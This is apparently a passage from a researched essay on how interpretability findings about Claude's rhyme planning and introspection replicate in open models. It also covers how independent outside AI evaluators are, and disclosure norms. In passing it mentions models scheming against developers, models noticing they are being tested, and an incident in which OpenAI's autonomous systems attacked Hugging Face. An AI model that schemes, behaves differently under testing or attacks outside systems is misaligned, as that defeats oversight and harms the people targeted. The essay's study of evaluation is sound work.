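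Jacopin's graphs, like Anthropic's, were flat except for a single spike, but the spike was in a different place. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word. In six of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention had an effect only at the last token, and in the seventh it had an effect only one token before that. It had no effect at the line break. A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would produce the same graph. The injected word became likely enough to change the model's output in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 48% and 85%.

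A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin also cut poems off at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. On Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of 703 of 720 lines. The effect had faded by the end of the line, about six words later.

Steering made the injected rhyme more common under one way of counting and less common under another. Under the rule Jacopin had fixed in advance, 38 of 720 steered lines ended with the injected rhyme, compared with 21 of 720 unsteered lines. This looks like weak evidence of planning, but a line that began with "around" could count as a success just by repeating the word at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the ending, the counts fell to 4 steered lines and 20 unsteered lines.

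This reversal doesn't show that steering drives the rhyme away. Jacopin chose the stricter rule after seeing the data and calls the recount exploratory. Because 98% of the steered lines began with the injected word, the rule also excludes nearly all of them but hardly any unsteered lines. A milder rule, which excludes only lines ending on the injected word, gives 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steering at the line break therefore had no clear effect on the rhyme, and the test was large enough to detect an effect far smaller than Anthropic's 70%.

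Jacopin may have been using the wrong features. Anthropic's researchers found theirs by working backwards from a finished line, whereas Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, a method that could miss a more abstract plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test that used no features, copying the model's entire internal state at the line break from one poem to a second that was identical except for the last word of the third line. The second poem's next line took the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, again a difference within the range of chance. This test covered only Gemma 2 2B because the Llama model rhymed too rarely.

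Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition, not a refutation. The paper also corrects Jacopin's earlier work, which had presented similar graphs as a replication of Anthropic's figure. There too, the intervention had worked only next to the rhyme word, and a coding error had made inactive rhyme features look active.

### Larger open models

Tests on larger models gave Anthropic's finding more support. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by taking the difference between its average activations on lines with two different rhymes and adding it at the end of a new line. Doing this at the line's last word changed the next line's rhyme in every model, and often the words before the rhyme too. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true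 joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But steering at the last word may only change the sound the model has to match, which the model can look back for when needed. Steering at the line break is closer to Anthropic's test, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

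In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) of Stanford tested whether language models use the information they store about an upcoming rhyme. They studied the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple probe could predict the coming rhyme word from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a line that had a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever did. Those two models kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line.

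The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval is 48% to 78%), but the models clearly differ. This difference also shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans at the line break, since Llama is more than twice as large as Gemma.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text before it. Qwen3 14B met this standard over short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" rather than "a" because features for "accountant" were already active.

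Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line did little to prepare for it. Under the same steering, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme at the end of its original line as at the end of the line it had written while steered. In most of the Qwen3 14B couplets they inspected, the active features represented a sound rather than a particular word.

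Anthropic claimed that Claude planned around particular words, such as "rabbit", whereas both Maar et al. and Ma and Rui mainly measured whether they could change the rhyming sound. Their results support the idea that some models carry a rhyme forward from the line break, but they are weaker evidence that a model has already selected the word.

The teams differ in how close they are to Anthropic. Emmanuel Ameisen works there and co-wrote the original rhyme paper, and Michael Hanna did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Two of Maar's co-authors are at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Callum McDougall, is also listed as an author on the original paper. Jacopin, Ma and Rui list no affiliation with Anthropic. If loyalty to the company had shaped the results, Hanna and Ameisen would have been the most likely to report widespread planning, but they found little long-range planning in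 Qwen3.

### Reporting an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the preprint of a paper Anthropic published in 2025, examines whether models can notice and report their own internal states. Asking a model is not enough, because its training data includes many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings that it can imitate. Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal state and checked whether its answer changed to match.

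To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to Claude's activity while telling it that researchers could inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one. Another Claude model graded the answers, counting one as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the thought correctly.

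In trials with an injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength Lindsey found, and less often at other settings. The commercial models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is well below 20%.

One simple explanation is that injecting any pattern makes a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later paper on the same effect, Godet found that shift in another model, Mistral 22B. But Godet also found that the model could detect injections at above-chance rates in a task that didn't require a yes-or-no answer.

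The conclusions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* are more cautious than its title. Lindsey calls the introspective ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and says the experiments don't directly demonstrate that Claude represents facts about its own states. Lindsey suggests one possible mechanism, which would detect when the model's activity departs from what the context would normally produce.

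### Tricked prompts

Lindsey's main test lacked the control needed to check that suggestion. Every injected trial was also an unusual trial, so a model that reacted to anything odd would give the same answers as one that monitored its own activity. A correct detection is therefore almost no evidence for one explanation over the other (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) work at New York University and thank Lindsey for feedback on their paper, *Can LLMs Introspect?* They added a different kind of unusual trial, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that could sense interference with its activity should not report an injection in these trials.

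Singh and colleagues first checked whether open-weight models showed the original effect. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B did, correctly detecting a fair number of injections with very few false alarms on normal trials. Gemma 3 27B largely did, but Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. They say that, if the test measured introspection, Llama would be substantially better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested.

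Llama and Qwen3 also often reported an injected thought when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt. The only other answer allowed was that nothing unusual had happened, so an injection may have been the closest available description of a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation of the text. Llama still did little better than chance and favoured the injection answer. Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

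These failures undermine the claim that success in the original test shows awareness of internal states. They don't show that Claude Opus 4.1 would fail, because it might separate the two cases even if Llama cannot. They also don't rule out introspective ability in the open models, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a person might notice that something feels wrong without knowing the cause.

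Singh and colleagues found a more basic fault in two introspection studies by other groups. In one, a model was given prompts containing a factual conflict, such as a suggestion that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict a label derived from its own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the two names, and none of the model's later computations, did at least as well as the model. Anthropic's work on introspection is therefore not the only such work to lack a control.

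### What happens inside the model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the computations behind the effect. Its authors include researchers from Anthropic, the Anthropic Fellows Program, MIT and the research centre Constellation, so it is not an outside test in the way the New York University paper is. But its main experiments use open-weight models, and the team released its code.

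The team studied mainly Gemma 3 27B and found that it detected injected concepts at moderate rates. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text could not do this. It reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one, roughly as often as in trials with one. In another model family, OLMo, the ability appeared after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The team then traced a two-stage mechanism. Certain features in Gemma, which the team calls gates, push it towards answering no by default. An injected concept activates many other features, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate computations in later layers. The team also showed that no single direction in the model's activity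 accounted for detection, which ruled out the simplest version of the yes-bias explanation.

This supports Lindsey's claim that a real internal process underlies the reports. It also makes the process look much like the anomaly detector Lindsey had proposed, which is compatible with Singh and colleagues' criticism. An obvious next experiment is to test whether a prompt about being obsessed with bread suppresses the same gates as an injection of "bread". If it does, the gates respond to strangeness in general. If it doesn't, Gemma has information that could distinguish the two cases but doesn't use it when asked.

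The paper's abstract overstates how robust one result is. It describes detection with no false alarms "across diverse prompts and dialogue formats", but the experiments found exceptions. False alarms rose when the prompt hinted at what an injection feels like or didn't mention injections at all. Gemma also reported injections that hadn't happened when the researchers set the test inside a story.

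### Three different kinds of success

"Replicated" can mean that the effect also appears in other models, that the original explanation holds up in new tests, or that the finding holds for the original model. The evidence on Claude's rhyme planning and introspection differs for each meaning.

Both effects also appear in models unrelated to Anthropic's. Gemma 3 27B uses rhyme information at the line break, and several open models report injected concepts but rarely claim to detect one when nothing was injected. Neither effect appears in every model, and Jacopin's small models show no sign of a plan at the line break. Still, a quirk of Anthropic's own software that misled its researchers would not easily explain why unrelated models behave in these ways.

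Outside tests give less support to the explanations. Tests on Gemma 3 27B support the general idea that models plan rhymes, but there is less evidence outside Claude that models choose a particular word and build the line around it. The introspection tests favour a weaker explanation, that models sometimes react to an anomaly. Lindsey had already raised this possibility, so the tests weaken a strong reading of "introspective awareness" more than the paper's detailed claims.

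Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether either result holds for the original model without access to its internals. Singh and colleagues say this is why they did not replicate Lindsey's experiment directly, and Maar and colleagues make the same complaint about the rhyme study. An outside test on another model is evidence for or against a claim about Claude only to the extent that the tested model resembles Claude.

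Tests on other models can differ widely in how much evidence they give about Claude, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader is 77% sure that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Very small models would probably fail to plan whether or not Claude does, say with a 90% chance if Claude plans and a 97% chance if it doesn't. Jacopin's negative result then lowers the reader's confidence only to 76%. Finding a large open model that plans might be twice as likely if Claude plans too, and would raise confidence from 77% to 87%. Most of what outsiders have learned about Claude's rhymes therefore comes from tests of Gemma 3 27B.

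As with the bridge feature, tests on other models would be very unlikely to expose a misreported measurement.

### Do company findings replicate less well?

The rhyme and introspection cases cannot show whether company findings replicate less well than academic ones, because both original results came from Anthropic and there are no academic results to compare them with. Other researchers also chose to test these results because they were famous and surprising. Results chosen that way, like the papers Amgen tested, may be less likely to replicate than ordinary findings.

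The mistakes in these papers also don't divide clearly by employer. A paper with Anthropic authors has an abstract that goes beyond its data. Jacopin, who works outside the large AI companies, had earlier presented a different effect as a replication of Anthropic's. Maar and colleagues, a mixed team from universities and Google DeepMind, call planning universal based on a test that may partly measure something else. These cases are too few to estimate an error rate for any group.

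In 2019 Edward Raff published a study of reproducibility in machine learning, covering 255 papers that he and his colleagues had tried to implement without looking at the original code. Such a study can show how often a paper describes an algorithm well enough for someone else to rebuild it, but not whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is correct. If another team rebuilt Lindsey's injection test and got the same 20%, researchers would still disagree about what the 20% means.

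A fair comparison of company and university interpretability research would need papers from both that make similar claims about the same open-weight models. Researchers would have to choose the papers by a fixed rule, so that famous results didn't dominate, and define success in advance. They would also have to record whether each effect replicated separately from whether further tests supported its explanation, because this section's evidence suggests that a company's finding could easily replicate even if its explanation failed.

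The comparison would also have to be large. If 60% of academic findings replicated and 45% of company findings did, researchers would need about 170 findings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Replicating even one finding can take thousands of samples and many decisions about strengths, features and prompts, as Jacopin's study shows.

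Findings about closed models are the hardest for outsiders to check. Counting them as failures would penalise companies for results that may be true, but excluding them would limit the comparison to open models. The comparison could therefore show that company research on open models is as reliable as academic research, yet provide little evidence about company research on Claude.

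## Whether outside checkers are independent, and what they can examine

Independent replication requires people who don't share the company's interests and who have access to whatever the company studied. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it. The developer of a closed model decides who may examine it, and often what they may examine and publish.

### What open weights allow

The outside tests of steering, rhyme planning and introspection all used open-weight models because researchers can examine and alter these models and publish the results without asking anyone's permission.

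Companies sometimes release tools as well, which saves outsiders time and money, but faults in those tools can distort outsiders' results. When Wu and colleagues tested Google's sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, bad published labels made the company's method look worse at detecting concepts than it was.

A fault in a tool that outside researchers take from the company could also bias their results in the company's favor. If the company released the grading model from the earlier example, which counts garbled answers as compliance, ten papers that used it could look like strong support for the company's claim and all be wrong for the same reason.

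Agreement from an outside team is therefore stronger evidence when the team relies less on the company's tools. A team that runs the company's code on the company's SAE and gets the same number has mostly confirmed that the company reported the number correctly. If the team trains its own SAE on the same model, it can also catch a fault in the original SAE, and if it uses a linear probe instead, it may catch a fault in SAEs generally. Disagreement can be harder to interpret when a team uses its own tools, because those tools may be worse than the company's, as Llama Scope's SAEs may have been.

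### Access by permission

Ordinary customers of a closed model can send it text and read the reply, but they can't see its internal activity. Anyone who wants to see more needs the company's consent. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and before releasing GPT-5 it arranged for outsiders to test for risks including deception. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, test their most capable internal models. They also let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

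A chain of thought is text that the model writes, but to check the bridge feature, outsiders would have to read and alter Claude's internal activity, which a company may be more reluctant to allow. That access could reveal technical details that Anthropic has kept secret, such as the model's size.

What outside checkers can examine also depends on when they get access. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a dangerous model may already have done harm inside the company. Outsiders who see only the model also can't judge the company's monitoring, and the model may notice that they are testing it. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous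 systems attacked a company that hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development, so late testing could not have caught it. Apollo would get more work if companies accepted this argument, but Anthropic's own experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support the point about models noticing tests.

### Goodfire

It can be hard to tell whether an outside checker is independent of AI developers. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for examining the insides of models.

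On 15 October 2026, the Goodfire researcher Cammarata published an essay arguing that neural networks are easier to read than the field had thought. Cammarata supported the claim with an audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind publicly objected that the claim stretched the meaning of "readable" too far.

Motives are easy to find on either side. Goodfire's business depends on people being able to read models, so the essay's message suits the company. But the essay also undermines the case for SAEs, the method that Goodfire's investor Anthropic helped make famous. Nanda works for a competitor of Anthropic, but his team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs.

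Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, so readers don't have to settle the dispute by comparing motives. A sceptic could pick neurons at random, label each one from some of the texts that activate it, and measure how well the label predicts its activity on other texts. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score reflects learning. People might still disagree about what score counts as "readable", but they could agree on a threshold before anyone ran the test.

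Meanwhile, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as staff tried to work out how OpenAI's systems had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another role (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

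The talks show an interest that wouldn't appear in a list of funders, though they don't show that Cammarata slanted the essay. If a buyer is considering paying billions for a start-up partly because of one researcher's thesis, the start-up's shareholders have a reason to hope that the thesis holds up.

On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four "embedded assessors", outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Goodfire is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug their training. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can use it to check OpenAI's claims only to the extent that Goodfire publishes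 what it finds.

Of the four organisations, Goodfire has the assignment closest to interpretability research. It also has financial ties to, or has recently discussed deals with, two rival developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. None of the four assignments, as announced, involves trying to replicate a published interpretability finding.

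### What a rival's interest adds

A rival company has the expertise and computing power to check a developer's work, and a reason to look hard for mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 appeared better aligned than Claude, a result Anthropic had no commercial reason to want. Anthropic also said that sharing findings helps because no single team can explore every useful way to design such tests. The tests Anthropic described studied models' behavior in simulated situations, so they did not check any claim about internal computations.

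Readers should discount a rival's criticism for the same reason they discount a developer's good news. In the earlier refusal example, a reader is 51% sure of the company's claim after its selective report, and one honestly reported failure from an outside laboratory lowers that to 19%. Suppose a rival instead runs the test three times and announces a failure if it gets at least one. Even if the claim is true, the rival has a 49% chance of getting a failure to announce, so the announcement should lower the reader's confidence only to 34%. But if the rival admits that all three attempts succeeded, the reader should be more than 99% sure of the claim.

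But a rival has little reason to publish that admission. Rivals also all benefit if the public trusts AI, and a company that expects a competitor to test its models next year may test that competitor's models less strictly this year. A rival can't examine a closed model's internals without permission, so competition is most useful as a check when the research uses open-weight models.

### OpenAI's terms

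OpenAI's embedded assessments followed Altman's promise on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already announced plans for a similar programme. OpenAI's assessors are Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures, "cool off periods" and disclosure periods before publication. Cooling-off rules usually make people wait before they move between an overseer and the organisation it oversees. The wait makes assessors less tempted to write a gentle report in the hope of a job.

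Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week pilot that begins in early December. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access.

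Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even if those results are the most worrying. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

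Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

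In September OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when publication would help attackers, but it also lets a company announce a problem and its solution together, so readers need to know which version of the model the assessors tested.

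The most useful part of Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI may be the right to describe what OpenAI withheld. Transluce says it will report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of Apollo's work, calls it "meta-transparency", and treats it as essential to the pilot.

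A calculation with invented numbers shows why this right matters. Suppose an assessor runs the refusal test once, and the company blocks half of all failures but no successes. A reader who knows the test took place should treat silence as a failure and lower their confidence from 51% to 19%. Now suppose the company also blocks 30% of successes to protect trade secrets. Silence then lowers the reader's confidence only to 43%, because it could have an innocent explanation. If the assessor can say whether a redaction hides something important to its conclusions, the company can't as easily use confidentiality to hide bad news.

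### Whether the access is enough

Critics soon said that OpenAI had promised more than it was giving. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee might reasonably decide not to report something embarrassing.

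Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise". Korbak has inside knowledge, though he may also have a grievance because OpenAI had recently fired him. But Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

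OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

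The dispute is some evidence that Apollo is willing to criticise OpenAI, whichever side is right about the scope. Apollo had worked with the company before and presumably wants access again, but it still complained in public less than three weeks after announcing the pilot. That makes Apollo less likely to hide an unwelcome finding, though Apollo can't report on training it never sees.

### Who pays the checkers

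Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but much of its money comes from people who work at AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, states that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. All of this came as unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, not from the companies. Transluce says it has never done a paid evaluation.

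Transluce's policy rules out funding that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse or dependant, may not evaluate that developer's systems. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce may remove them from the evaluation or supervise their work more closely. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it received money from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of any of these companies.

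These rules limit what any one donor can demand, but Transluce still depends on its donors as a group. If it published something that angered many Anthropic employees, it might lose up to a third of its income. The same money creates a different worry in the OpenAI pilot, because Transluce is examining OpenAI after receiving five times as much from Anthropic employees as from OpenAI employees. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone which way Transluce might be biased, but they can use them to decide which of its findings most need a second check.

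The percentages may also understate how much of the money comes from people with a stake in AI. Under the policy, donors count as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so an outside investor would not count, nor would a former employee who still owned millions of dollars of shares.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and its critic

Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, thinks ties like these exist throughout the field of AI evaluation. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had said in an open letter on embedded evaluation that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators.

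In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members don't meet that description. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, had worked for OpenAI and for a charity linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much AI safety research. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded from oil wealth paid the evaluators.

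The comparison is useful for judging public trust. Bak-Coleman treats independence as a matter of what a reasonable outsider would accept, and many outsiders would reject that arrangement. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much to believe a particular finding, because the ties may bias evaluators in opposite directions. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring results, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones, and some donors probably have both motives. The essay maps the connections but doesn't test whether evaluators with more of them reach different conclusions.

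People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the Forum's standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman then argued in a second post that the 19-page document has large gaps.

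AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI in 2025, joined METR and helped produce its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his recent employment at OpenAI. Readers should have been told, but the example also shows why a former employer doesn't reveal the direction of a bias, since Cunningham had left complaining that OpenAI treated research as advocacy.

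In another case, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the job talks, which the question did not require, and those disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. So METR did not simply give Anthropic a favorable report, although a company about to sell shares might not have minded people thinking that its technology was advancing fast.

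AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly ban a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares that Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. The post cites Goodfire as a case where the gap could matter, if Anthropic still owns its stake in the company.

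Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, doesn't address the pressure evaluators may feel to protect future access, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce could well feel pressure over access in its pilot with OpenAI. The two plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so OpenAI will be deciding how much access to offer next at about the time Transluce reports.

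The standard's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts could cover a job offer or a sister's shares, even though no question on the checklist mentions them. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would be an easy improvement.

### Degrees of independence

No checker is completely independent, so it helps to ask separately about money, jobs, access and control over publication. Money and jobs affect how much checkers want a particular answer. Access limits which mistakes they can find, since even a checker with no financial ties can't correct an error in data it never sees. Control over publication determines which findings reach readers.

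Suppose one university team takes an unrestricted grant from Anthropic, tests a published claim on Qwen3-32B and releases its code. Another team takes no company money but works inside a developer's offices on a model it can't name, and the developer can redact its report. The second team's findings may deserve a larger discount, even though it appears more independent, because nobody else can repeat them, whereas anyone can rerun the first team's experiment.

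Funding and employment matter more when the evidence is hard to check. If a team with inside access concludes that a closed model is safe, readers have to trust the team's judgement about which tests to run and when to stop looking, and a conflict of interest could influence both choices. A second team with different funders would help, but much less if the developer picked both teams and gave them the same data.

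To check a claim about Claude's internals convincingly, a team with no ties to Anthropic would also have to draw its own sample of features, choose the comparisons and run the interventions itself. It would need the right to publish the scores whatever they were, with redactions only for details such as the model's size. Anthropic could allow this without releasing Claude's weights. If Anthropic supplied only features that its own researchers had selected, even an independent team could do little more than confirm that those examples work.

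## What disclosure and peer review are meant to do, and what they achieve

Independent teams rarely test an interpretability paper by sampling their own features and running their own interventions. For most papers, readers depend on the ordinary safeguards of scientific publishing: authors disclose their interests, other researchers review the work, and some authors register their plans in advance or release their materials. These safeguards protect against different kinds of bias, so a paper can satisfy one and still mislead in a way that only another would catch.

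### What authors have to disclose

Disclosing a conflict of interest is supposed to help readers correct for its effect on a study, which disclosure doesn't prevent. It may also discourage researchers from taking on interests they would have to disclose.

Thousands of medical journals use a standard disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) requires authors to report every relationship or activity that might bias their work or appear to, including jobs, shares, patents and consulting. Articles should also explain the sponsor's part in designing the study, analysing the data and writing the report, whether the sponsor restricted publication, and how much access the authors had to the data. Deliberately omitting information the form requires is misconduct,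 but ICMJE can't enforce its rules at the many journals that adopt them voluntarily. According to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026), this year's revision changed the passages on access to trial data and on listing funding sources.

*Science* asks authors about conflicts of interest from the previous five years and *Nature* asks about the previous three, as Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*.

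NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to list funding and competing interests in a *Funding Transparency Statement*, which also asks about third-party support during the 36 months before submission. The 2020 wording gave computing hardware and cloud services as examples of support, which matters for academics who get their computing power from companies. But authors add the statement only after their paper is accepted, so it can't influence the reviewers.

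For in-house research, a list of funders adds little, because the authors' employer is already listed under the title. Readers would learn more from the answers to ICMJE's questions about the sponsor's role. Someone who sees "Anthropic" on a paper knows that the authors' employer has a stake in the result, but not who could have stopped publication or whether anyone asked for changes.

### What readers do with a disclosure

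In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published the experiment on doctors that prompted Drazen's editorial. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 of the 503 internists they approached took part. Each read short summaries of three trials of invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the methods (low, medium or high) and the funding statement. One version didn't mention funding, another named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a third named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. This made 27 versions (Darrow, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*, 2012).

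The doctors trusted NIH-funded trials most and company-funded trials least, with unlabelled trials in between. They had less confidence in the company's results and were less willing to prescribe its drug. They also rated the company's trials as less rigorous, even though the methods were the same. A doctor who marks down both the methods and the results because of the funding may be counting one bias twice, a mistake that worried Sterne.

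Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that the doctors marked down strong and weak trials by similar amounts. This concerned the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour should be a primary determinant of its credibility. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* defends the doctors. However good the methods look, readers can't tell from a summary whether data were withheld, failures went unpublished or a ghostwriter was involved. If these problems are more common in company research, it makes sense to discount it, though nobody knows by exactly how much.

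Even so, it is probably wrong to discount every trial equally. In the earlier calculations, four hidden attempts beyond the published one lowered a reader's confidence by 26 percentage points when the test's false positive rate was one in ten, but by only about one point when it was one in a thousand. Good methods therefore protect against lucky results, though not against every kind of concealment.

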